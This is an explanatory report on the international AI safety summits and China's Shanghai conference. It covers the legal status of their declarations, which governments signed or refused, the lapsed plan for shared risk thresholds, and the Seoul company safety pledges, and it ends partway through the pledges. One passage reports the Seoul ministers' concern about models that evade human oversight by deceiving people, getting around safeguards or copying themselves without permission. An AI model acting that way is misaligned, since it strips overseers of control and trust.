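# The World Artificial Intelligence Conference and the International AI Summits as Venues for Safety Commitments

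## The meetings, and what makes a commitment binding

Since 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. China runs a separate and older event, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), every year in Shanghai. At these meetings, governments and AI companies make safety promises, such as to test powerful models before release or share what they learn about the dangers. Almost all of the promises are voluntary. The main exception is an agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a new international organisation.

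It is worth knowing whether any such promises are binding, and whether the non-binding ones have changed what states and companies do.

### How the series began

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do, and the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited their warning. In May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which the government considered the three most advanced AI developers. He argued for a summit on the grounds that no country could deal with the risks alone. Britain also had commercial reasons, which it stated openly. The same press release ranked the country third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, said that leaving the European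 Union let it act faster, and welcomed the American software company Palantir's decision to put its European AI headquarters there.

Britain confined the summit to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls for a wider scope weeks before the meeting opened. The guest list was also short. The UK government argued in its introduction to the summit that an AI system's design, training data and uses can interact in ways that are nearly impossible to predict, and that a small group who had already thought about the problem should begin the conversation. Its *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* lists five objectives, none of which was a treaty: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for further international work, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research,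 and a showcase of AI's benefits.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, further justified Britain's actions by saying that, until then, only the companies that built new models had tested them for safety. He also said that Britain had invited China, against some advice, because a serious strategy had to include all the leading AI powers. Sunak announced that Bletchley would be the first of a series, with South Korea and France both hosting summits the following year. South Korea did so, with Britain as co-host, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The French summit was delayed until February 2025, which gave nobody a legal ground for complaint.

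By then the summits had changed in size and purpose. Britain had admitted about 100 people from some 30 countries, whereas France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. France also replaced "safety" in the title with "action", which in practice meant adopting AI and investing in it. India planned a five-day event, according to the state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), but more than 300,000 people registered and the government added a sixth day. Most of them came for an exhibition. The organisers closed the site to the public on 19 February for restricted sessions, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026). The New Delhi summit thus looked much like the Shanghai conference, which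 has long combined a trade fair with official speeches.

| Date | Host | Official name | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit 2023 | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing; chair's summary |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a company pledge |
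| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | India-AI Impact Summit 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration; New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a company pledge |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet |
| Yearly since 2018 | China (Shanghai) | World Artificial Intelligence Conference; since 2024 also High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance | Shanghai Declaration (2024); action plan on global AI governance (2025); agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (2026) |

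*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the next summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the intended results as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches". Some of the people the Swiss hope to attract want more than that. Consultations for the *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but no implementation. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit.

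### Treaties, declarations, statements and pledges

The documents in the last column of the table differ in legal status, and their titles don't reliably show how. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard statement of the rules, defines a **treaty** in Article 2 as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that, above all, the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties.

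At these summits, a **declaration** is a text that governments endorse politically and that creates no legal duty. Governments often choose the word to signal that they are stating aspirations, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992 on the environment. But a text called a declaration can also be binding. The Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty. The difference depends on what the states intended. Signs of an intention to be bound include the use of "shall" rather than "recognise" or "take note", clauses on ratification and on the date when the duties start, and registration with the United Nations, which the UN Charter requires for treaties. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is almost certainly not binding, since it has no clause on ratification or entry into force and uses the word "voluntary" ten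 times.

A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in several steps, and newspapers tend to report only the first. Signature alone can bind a state if the parties agree that it should, which is common for routine agreements between two countries. Larger treaties normally also require ratification, a later act by which a state formally consents to be bound. This gives a government time after signing to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that missed the signing can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

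In the meantime, the signatory has one limited duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, if several states signed a treaty to pool their records of AI accidents, a signatory would breach Article 18 by destroying its records, but not by withholding them while its parliament debated the treaty.

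**Entry into force** is the moment when a treaty starts to bind. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, often a number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must have consented to be bound. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations Treaty Collection published its guide in 1999. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify breaking it. It does not bind states that have not joined. Even a party may have excluded particular provisions for itself by a reservation, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

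A **chair's statement** ranks below a declaration because the host issues it in its own name and the participants do not sign it. Britain published several at Bletchley, including the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which it issued "in their capacity as Chair". The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) carried a notice that they were not British policy either. A chair's statement may therefore commit nobody, including the government that publishes it.

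A commitment's form is easy to overlook when a politician describes its content. At Bletchley, Sunak spoke of a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models before release. The written version is a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions, and opens by stating that their leaders "have recognised the importance" of bringing governments and AI developers together. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration the day before, is not on the list.

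A **company pledge** is a voluntary public promise that an AI company makes to a government or at a summit. It cannot be a treaty, however firmly it is worded, because only states and international organisations can conclude treaties. The Seoul and New Delhi commitments in the table are company pledges. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers the New Delhi commitments. A company can still become legally bound in other ways, such as through a contract or a national statute that repeats the promise.

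Lawyers use **soft law** as a loose name for rules and promises that guide behaviour but can't be enforced in court. Summit declarations and company pledges are both examples. Critics object to the name because law that binds no one is arguably not law, but it is useful because soft rules sometimes become binding. States adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without intending it to bind them, and parts of it later became binding as custom, the rules that states come to follow out of legal obligation.

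### Five questions to put to any outcome

Calling a promise "binding" or "non-binding" settles less than one would expect. Five questions give a fuller picture.

1. Does the text create a legal duty?
2. Who is bound?
3. Is the promise specific enough to be broken, and does it have a deadline?
4. Does anyone outside check?
5. Does anything follow from a breach?

The second question matters more for AI than for many other subjects because private companies build most of the models that worry governments, and treaties bind states. For a treaty's terms to apply to a company, a state has to join the treaty and then pass a law or use an existing one.

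An invented example shows how much the wording can change. Here is a promise about testing, written weakly:

> Participants recognise the importance of testing advanced AI models and intend to share relevant results where appropriate.

And here is the same promise in a strong form, as an article of a treaty:

> By 1 January 2029, each party shall prohibit developers on its territory from releasing any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until a public laboratory has tested it for 60 days. Inspectors appointed by the secretariat may examine the test records. If the inspectors find a party in breach, that party shall lose its vote and its access to other parties' results until it complies.

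| Question | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty? | No. "Recognise" and "intend" signal a political statement | Yes, once the treaty is in force |
| Who is bound? | Nobody | States that have ratified; developers only through those states' own laws |
| Specific, with a deadline? | No. A state that shares nothing can answer that nothing was appropriate | Yes: a size of model, a number of days and a date |
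| Outside check? | None | Inspectors with access to the records |
| Consequence of a breach? | None, beyond criticism | Loss of the vote and of shared results |

Fewer states would sign the strong version. Its precision could also become a weakness, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with computing power below the limit. The weak version would not go out of date in this way, since it sets no requirements.

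Most real promises fall somewhere between the two, and a promise can be strong on some of the five questions and weak on others. If governments ratified a treaty containing the weak sentence, they would have a legal duty that is almost impossible to violate. If a company voluntarily pledged to wait 60 days for outside tests before any release from 1 January 2029, there would be no treaty and probably no court that could enforce the pledge, but any journalist could see within a week of a premature release that the company had broken its word. The company's pledge looks more useful than the treaty.

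### Legal force and practical effect

A commitment's legal force is separate from its practical effect, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A voluntary text can change behaviour by giving officials a mandate to hire staff and spend money, supplying legislators with ready-made wording, or giving critics something to quote. A treaty may fail to enter into force, or may require its members to do only what they were already doing.

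Governments treat non-binding texts as meaningful. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement, although it would have placed no legal duty on them. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. These refusals suggest that governments care about what their signatures signal, but whether signing changes what they do afterwards is harder to establish.

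A promise and an action can share a cause, so a state or company that keeps a promise might have acted the same way without it. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done. For example, Sunak counted the agreement on testing among the Bletchley summit's achievements, and said that the British and American governments had made it possible by deciding to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. On that account, the institutes helped produce the agreement, and it would be a mistake to credit the agreement with creating them. The summit may still have sped up their creation, since a government about to host one has good reason to want something to announce.

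## What governments declared at the four summits, and who refused to sign

Governments issued five main joint texts at the first four AI summits, two of them in Seoul. None is legally binding. Between the first text and the last, the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 89, and all mention of catastrophic or severe risk disappeared. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris text but later endorsed the New Delhi text, which committed them to even less.

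### How a summit declaration is made

The host of a summit chooses whom to invite to each session. The UK government left China out of its session on safety testing at Bletchley Park, and in Seoul the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. A government whose name is missing from a declaration may therefore have refused to sign, or may not have been invited to.

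Officials then negotiate the text, usually well before any leader travels. The Paris negotiations are unusually well documented because the European Union needed its member states' approval to endorse the text. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the steps. On 2 December 2024 the Council, where the member governments sit, authorised the European Commission to negotiate a non-binding text. National delegates discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The copy that delegates received the next day, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial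 Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX countries" in place of the number of participants.

France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had also run a working group on AI governance for seven months. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, the group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

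The other summits seem to have worked similarly. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's opening day, so the discussions there can hardly have shaped it (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters, 2023). The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the New Delhi text as it stood six days before its adoption. Only small corrections separate that text from the final version, although its list of endorsers still has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". By the time leaders arrive at a summit, most can decide only whether to endorse the text.

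"Signing" here loosely means endorsing the text. The host publishes a list of the governments that endorse it, and others can join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting.

### Bletchley Park: a warning of catastrophe

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has the bluntest warning in the series. Its signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models. People might misuse a model, or they might lose control of it because it did not behave as intended. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought frontier AI might also make disinformation worse.

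The promises are much weaker than the warning. Most of the verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "welcome", "note" and "encourage", which commit governments to nothing. The strongest is "resolve", which governments used for cooperating on frontier risks, supporting an international network of safety research and keeping up a global dialogue. They also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which leaves each government to judge when action is appropriate. They planned to build national safety policies, while recognising that these might differ. They said frontier AI companies had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The only item with a date was the expectation that governments would meet again in 2024, which they did.

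Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the text. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. China's signature is valuable as evidence that in 2023 Beijing and Washington could both accept a public statement that AI might cause a catastrophe, though it did not oblige China to test any models.

### Seoul: two texts, and China on neither

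The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two easily confused texts with different endorsers. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both.

Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration at an online session on 21 May. It was endorsed by ten countries and the European Union, the same governments that had attended Britain's session on safety testing six months earlier. The declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and does not mention severe or catastrophic risk. In it, the leaders support efforts to create safety institutes and "note" a safety pledge that companies had made at the same summit. An annex expresses a shared ambition to build a network for AI safety research.

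Ministers met in person the next day and were much more specific. Their Seoul Ministerial Statement describes two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, who want chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The statement drops the word "catastrophic", but its descriptions are more useful to officials designing tests than the general warning from Bletchley.

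The ministers also recognised that they had a role in setting up national frameworks to manage such risks and in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models. Recognising this role did not commit them to either task. Their most specific undertaking was a plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, and the report describes below what happened to that plan.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union endorsed the Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new since Bletchley, while Brazil, Ireland and China had signed there but not in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* confirms that China's delegates attended in person and joined the day's discussion of safety, but The Independent reported that China did not sign. It may have disliked the content or resented its exclusion from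 the leaders' session, but both explanations are guesses. China stayed in the series and signed the texts of the next two summits.

### Paris: sixty names and no severe risks

The Paris Statement of February 2025 covers far more subjects than its predecessors, and safety takes up one short paragraph. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, environmental sustainability, good effects on jobs and avoiding market concentration. "Safe" appears in a list of adjectives with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The statement contains nothing about weapons, loss of control, frontier models or thresholds. The signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation).

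The statement does include some concrete projects, though none deals with severe risk. It announces a platform to support AI in the public interest, with nine founding countries according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). It also welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, which the agency's head promised to open on 10 April, as Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* reported. On most points, Bletchley offered nothing as specific as a named body with an opening date.

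Officials changed one sentence after the European Union approved the text. The circulated version said participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the final version, they only take note of discussions in other international forums. The reluctant governments still did not sign.

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, but most of the figures can be reconciled. The Canadian and French lists have 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* called all 60 countries. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported the Élysée as saying that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and evidently some did. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) took its figure from the Élysée a day later. Climate Action's total of 63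 is those 61 countries plus the two organisations. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, which suggests that one more signed late. CSIS gave 61 "countries and regional blocs", probably by mistaking the number of countries for the total.

Participants came to Paris from more than 100 countries, several dozen of which did not sign. But many participants worked for companies, universities or charities, so their presence doesn't mean their governments considered and rejected the text. Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the first Paris list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

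### The American and British refusals

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing, Pineau and colleagues reported. Most accounts rely on the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris the same day. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that Vance had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that he warned against excessive regulation. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, Vance also told the summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The speech doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the Paris Statement regulates nothing and contains little about safety. The more specific American objections that CSIS reported fit the text better. They concerned its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

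Britain cited objections on global governance and national security, but a spokesperson also told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The day before the refusal, the technology minister Peter Kyle said Britain was still negotiating, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Five months later, government minister Twycross (2025) repeated the official explanation almost word for word in reply to a question from the House of Lords.

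The two governments seem to have disliked the statement for different reasons. Washington thought it had too much about international governance, while London wanted more clarity on the subject. Many people still suspected that Britain was following the United States. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) mentioned this speculation in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, and Downing Street denied it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government could disagree with.

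The British explanation has some merit. The governments at Bletchley had discussed cyberattacks and biotechnology, and those at Seoul had discussed weapons, but the Paris Statement discusses none of these. A footnote in the French version also limits it to civil uses of AI, although it describes this as the approach of the earlier summits too. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, to which the same objections applied, since it is vaguer about governance and does not mention national security. The American position had changed by then. Two summits are too few to prove that Britain follows Washington, but the official reasons don't explain both decisions.

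Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on safe AI by refusing to sign. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, approved of the decision, partly because it doubted that environmental promises were compatible with the industry's need for energy.

### New Delhi: both powers, and seven themes

The declaration of February 2026 has seven themes, which India called *chakras*:

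- wider access to AI resources
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning skills and training
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, which is largely about energy

Each theme comes with one or more voluntary products, such as a charter, a set of principles or an online platform. Governments usually "take note of" the product, which falls short of approving it. The AI Impact Summit text on secure and trusted AI, for example, recognises the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. Under the same theme, governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

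The United States, China and Britain all endorsed it. The three had last endorsed the same main summit text at Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to one another could endorse the same text because it placed no obligations on them.

*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, suggests why the United States signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings concludes that the administration may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. The two texts support this. The New Delhi declaration omits all the Paris wording on inclusivity, gender equality, linguistic diversity, and the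 planned United Nations dialogue and scientific panel, and it promises respect for national sovereignty.

The number of endorsers is easier to settle than in Paris. On 21 February the total was 88, which the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, of which 89 are countries. A list of 89 names also circulates, which must have been compiled after Bangladesh joined but before Costa Rica and Guatemala were added. Of the 28 original Bletchley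 countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the final total.

| Text | Endorsers | United States and China | On severe risk | Most definite undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand since 2024 | Both | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperate on frontier risks; meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | United States only | Nothing | Support safety institutes |
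| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | United States only | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris Statement (2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; at least 61 countries later | China only | Nothing | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |
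| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Both | Nothing | Continued cooperation |

### What became of the shared risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers' plan on thresholds is the best test of what a summit declaration can do, because it named a task and a deadline. A **risk threshold** is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add protections or stop. Aviation has long used them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does policy research, gives an American example. Regulators there require that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, a government might set a threshold for the amount of computing power used in training, for what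 a model can do, or for the estimated probability of a disaster. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about danger.

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They didn't say who would write or consider the proposals, and they didn't commit to adopting any. The British government, however, presented the plan as a firm agreement. Its press release announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

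The OECD then ran a public consultation from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* (2024). The OECD's *Seeking your views* shows that the organisation asked whether thresholds based on computing power were suitable, what other kinds might be useful, and what should happen to a system that crossed one. The OECD received 45 contributions and also surveyed 166 members of its expert network.

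In preliminary results summarised by the OECD (2025), respondents largely agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes, with outsiders able to verify them and authorities able to enforce them. The obstacles included the lack of a reliable way to estimate risks or assess what models could do, conflicts of interest among those setting the thresholds, and disagreement about what to do after a breach. Some experts added that testing can help establish how dangerous a model is, but not how much danger a society should tolerate, which is a value judgement.

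Thresholds were discussed only on the margins of the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before it opened, the OECD and Britain's safety institute held a two-hour session on them at an engineering school outside the city. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the European Union's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields. The session came too late to influence the Paris Statement, because the European Commission had submitted the final text three days before the session.

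The speakers disagreed about how much the experience of older industries applies to AI. Some said frontier models are new, change quickly and have many uses, so there is little accident data for calculating probabilities. Others replied that nuclear power was also young when people started discussing thresholds for it. The OECD's account of the session ends with much the same open questions the OECD had asked the previous summer, about how to measure, how to build agreement and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

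Neither the Paris Statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the Seoul summit either. The summit for which the ministers had planned a joint proposal passed without one, and the governments did not set another deadline. Strictly speaking, the ministers broke no promise, since they had only declared an ambition to develop proposals, and officials and experts did spend some months on the question.

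Technical difficulty explains part of this, since even a determined group of governments might have failed to agree on a number in nine months. But it doesn't explain why the Paris text has no sentence renewing the plan, which would have been easy to add. France had built its summit around other subjects, and no government was responsible for keeping the item on the agenda.

Meanwhile, companies wrote their own thresholds. Participants in the Paris session noticed that these tended to cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. These dangers overlap with the ministers' list from Seoul. But the companies are choosing the threshold levels themselves, which the OECD's respondents had advised against.

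### Did the summits abandon safety?

*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, accused the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises on thresholds. That is true of the official text but slightly unfair to the session on 7 February. Transformer had leaked the draft a week earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-chairs the OECD group that discussed the threshold survey, called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign.

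*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argued that the programme left no room for companies to report on the safety promises they had made in Seoul, and that it sidelined the scientists who had written an international report on AI's risks. This criticism is harder to dismiss than the complaints about wording. Courts cannot enforce voluntary promises, so one of the few ways to apply pressure is to hold regular meetings where participants must account for what they did.

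Others argued that the early summits had been too narrow. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the United Nations' trade body, published an article calling Paris a success because it moved the debate from Bletchley's focus on risk towards innovation and the public good. Brookings explained the change similarly after New Delhi, saying that much of the world wants to use AI and fears exclusion through cost, regulation or systems that don't suit local needs. A government with no frontier developers and few computers may reasonably care more about access than about testing American models. CSIS added that the size of the Paris meeting made consensus much harder.

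Before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This suggests that the broader agenda represents what governments want fairly well, though it is less certain that it represents what the people they govern want.

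The defence's weak point is its assumption that the declarations had to drop severe risk to gain a larger membership. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which included passages on biological weapons and on models that evade human control. China accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. France and India, which later left severe risk out as hosts, had endorsed language on it at both earlier summits. A text on access and development could have kept a paragraph on severe risk, and most of the governments concerned had already agreed to one. The United States after January 2025 is a harder case. It might well have refused to sign a New Delhi declaration with such a paragraph, and India would then have had to choose between the paragraph and the American signature.

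The Bletchley warning was not binding, so dropping it released nobody from a duty, and officials and campaigners can still quote it as an agreed statement. The work on thresholds is the more serious loss. Governments had set themselves a defined task that companies could not credibly do alone, and they let it lapse at the first deadline.

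## The safety pledges companies have signed

The companies' freedom to choose their own thresholds dates from a pledge that sixteen of them made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish their rules for dangerous models before the Paris summit, and to abandon any model whose risks they could not keep within those rules. Companies have since signed pledges through a Chinese industry alliance, at the New Delhi summit, with the White House and, in November 2026, in Paris. None of these pledges creates a legal duty, so their value depends on how precise they are and whether outsiders can tell when a company breaks one.

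### Who signed in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day of the leaders' online session. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the pledge was described as a "historic first". The description is fair at least for geography, since earlier promises of this kind had come mostly from American companies, while the Seoul list also had signatories from Canada, France, the Gulf, South Korea and China. Zhipu, the Chinese signatory, joined although the hosts had not invited China's government that day.

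The list of companies that signed the Seoul pledge grew once, by four. The UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an update on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified the new signatories.

| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
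| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Nvidia is best known for selling the chips that the other members use to train their models, but it also develops models.

### What the Seoul companies promised

The companies first affirmed some practices that were already common. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies also said they would encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, and publicly report what their models can and cannot do. Nearly all of this repeats what seven American companies promised at the White House in July 2023.

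The new material is in eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. For this they promised to:

1. assess the risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where appropriate;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them;
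3. explain how they will choose and apply protections to keep risks within the thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, including going ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this.

The second outcome is accountability inside the company:

6. keep to the first five commitments, by assigning responsibilities and enough resources, and by reviewing how the company governs itself.

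The third is openness to outsiders, including governments:

7. be public about how they carry out the first six, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and share more detail privately with trusted bodies;
8. explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing the risks, the company's safety framework and its adherence to that framework.

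A **safety framework** is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. It contains the thresholds.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. It might set the threshold at the point where a model lets biology graduates plan dangerous laboratory work they could not plan with a search engine. To check, it gives such tasks to two groups of graduates, one with the model and one without, and compares the results. If the model helps too much, the company can train it to refuse such requests, filter its answers, restrict who may use it and guard the weights more closely. It then tests again with these protections in place, and may release the model if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no protection works, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or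 system at all".

### How firm is the promise to stop?

This is an unusual promise for a commercial company to sign, because a frontier model can be very expensive to train and competitors who had signed nothing would be free to carry on. But the company controls nearly every term of the promise. It sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its protections are good enough.

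The pledge limits this freedom somewhat. A company must explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should seek views from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit the international agreements that government has joined. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so merely promising to avoid "unacceptable harm" would not be enough.

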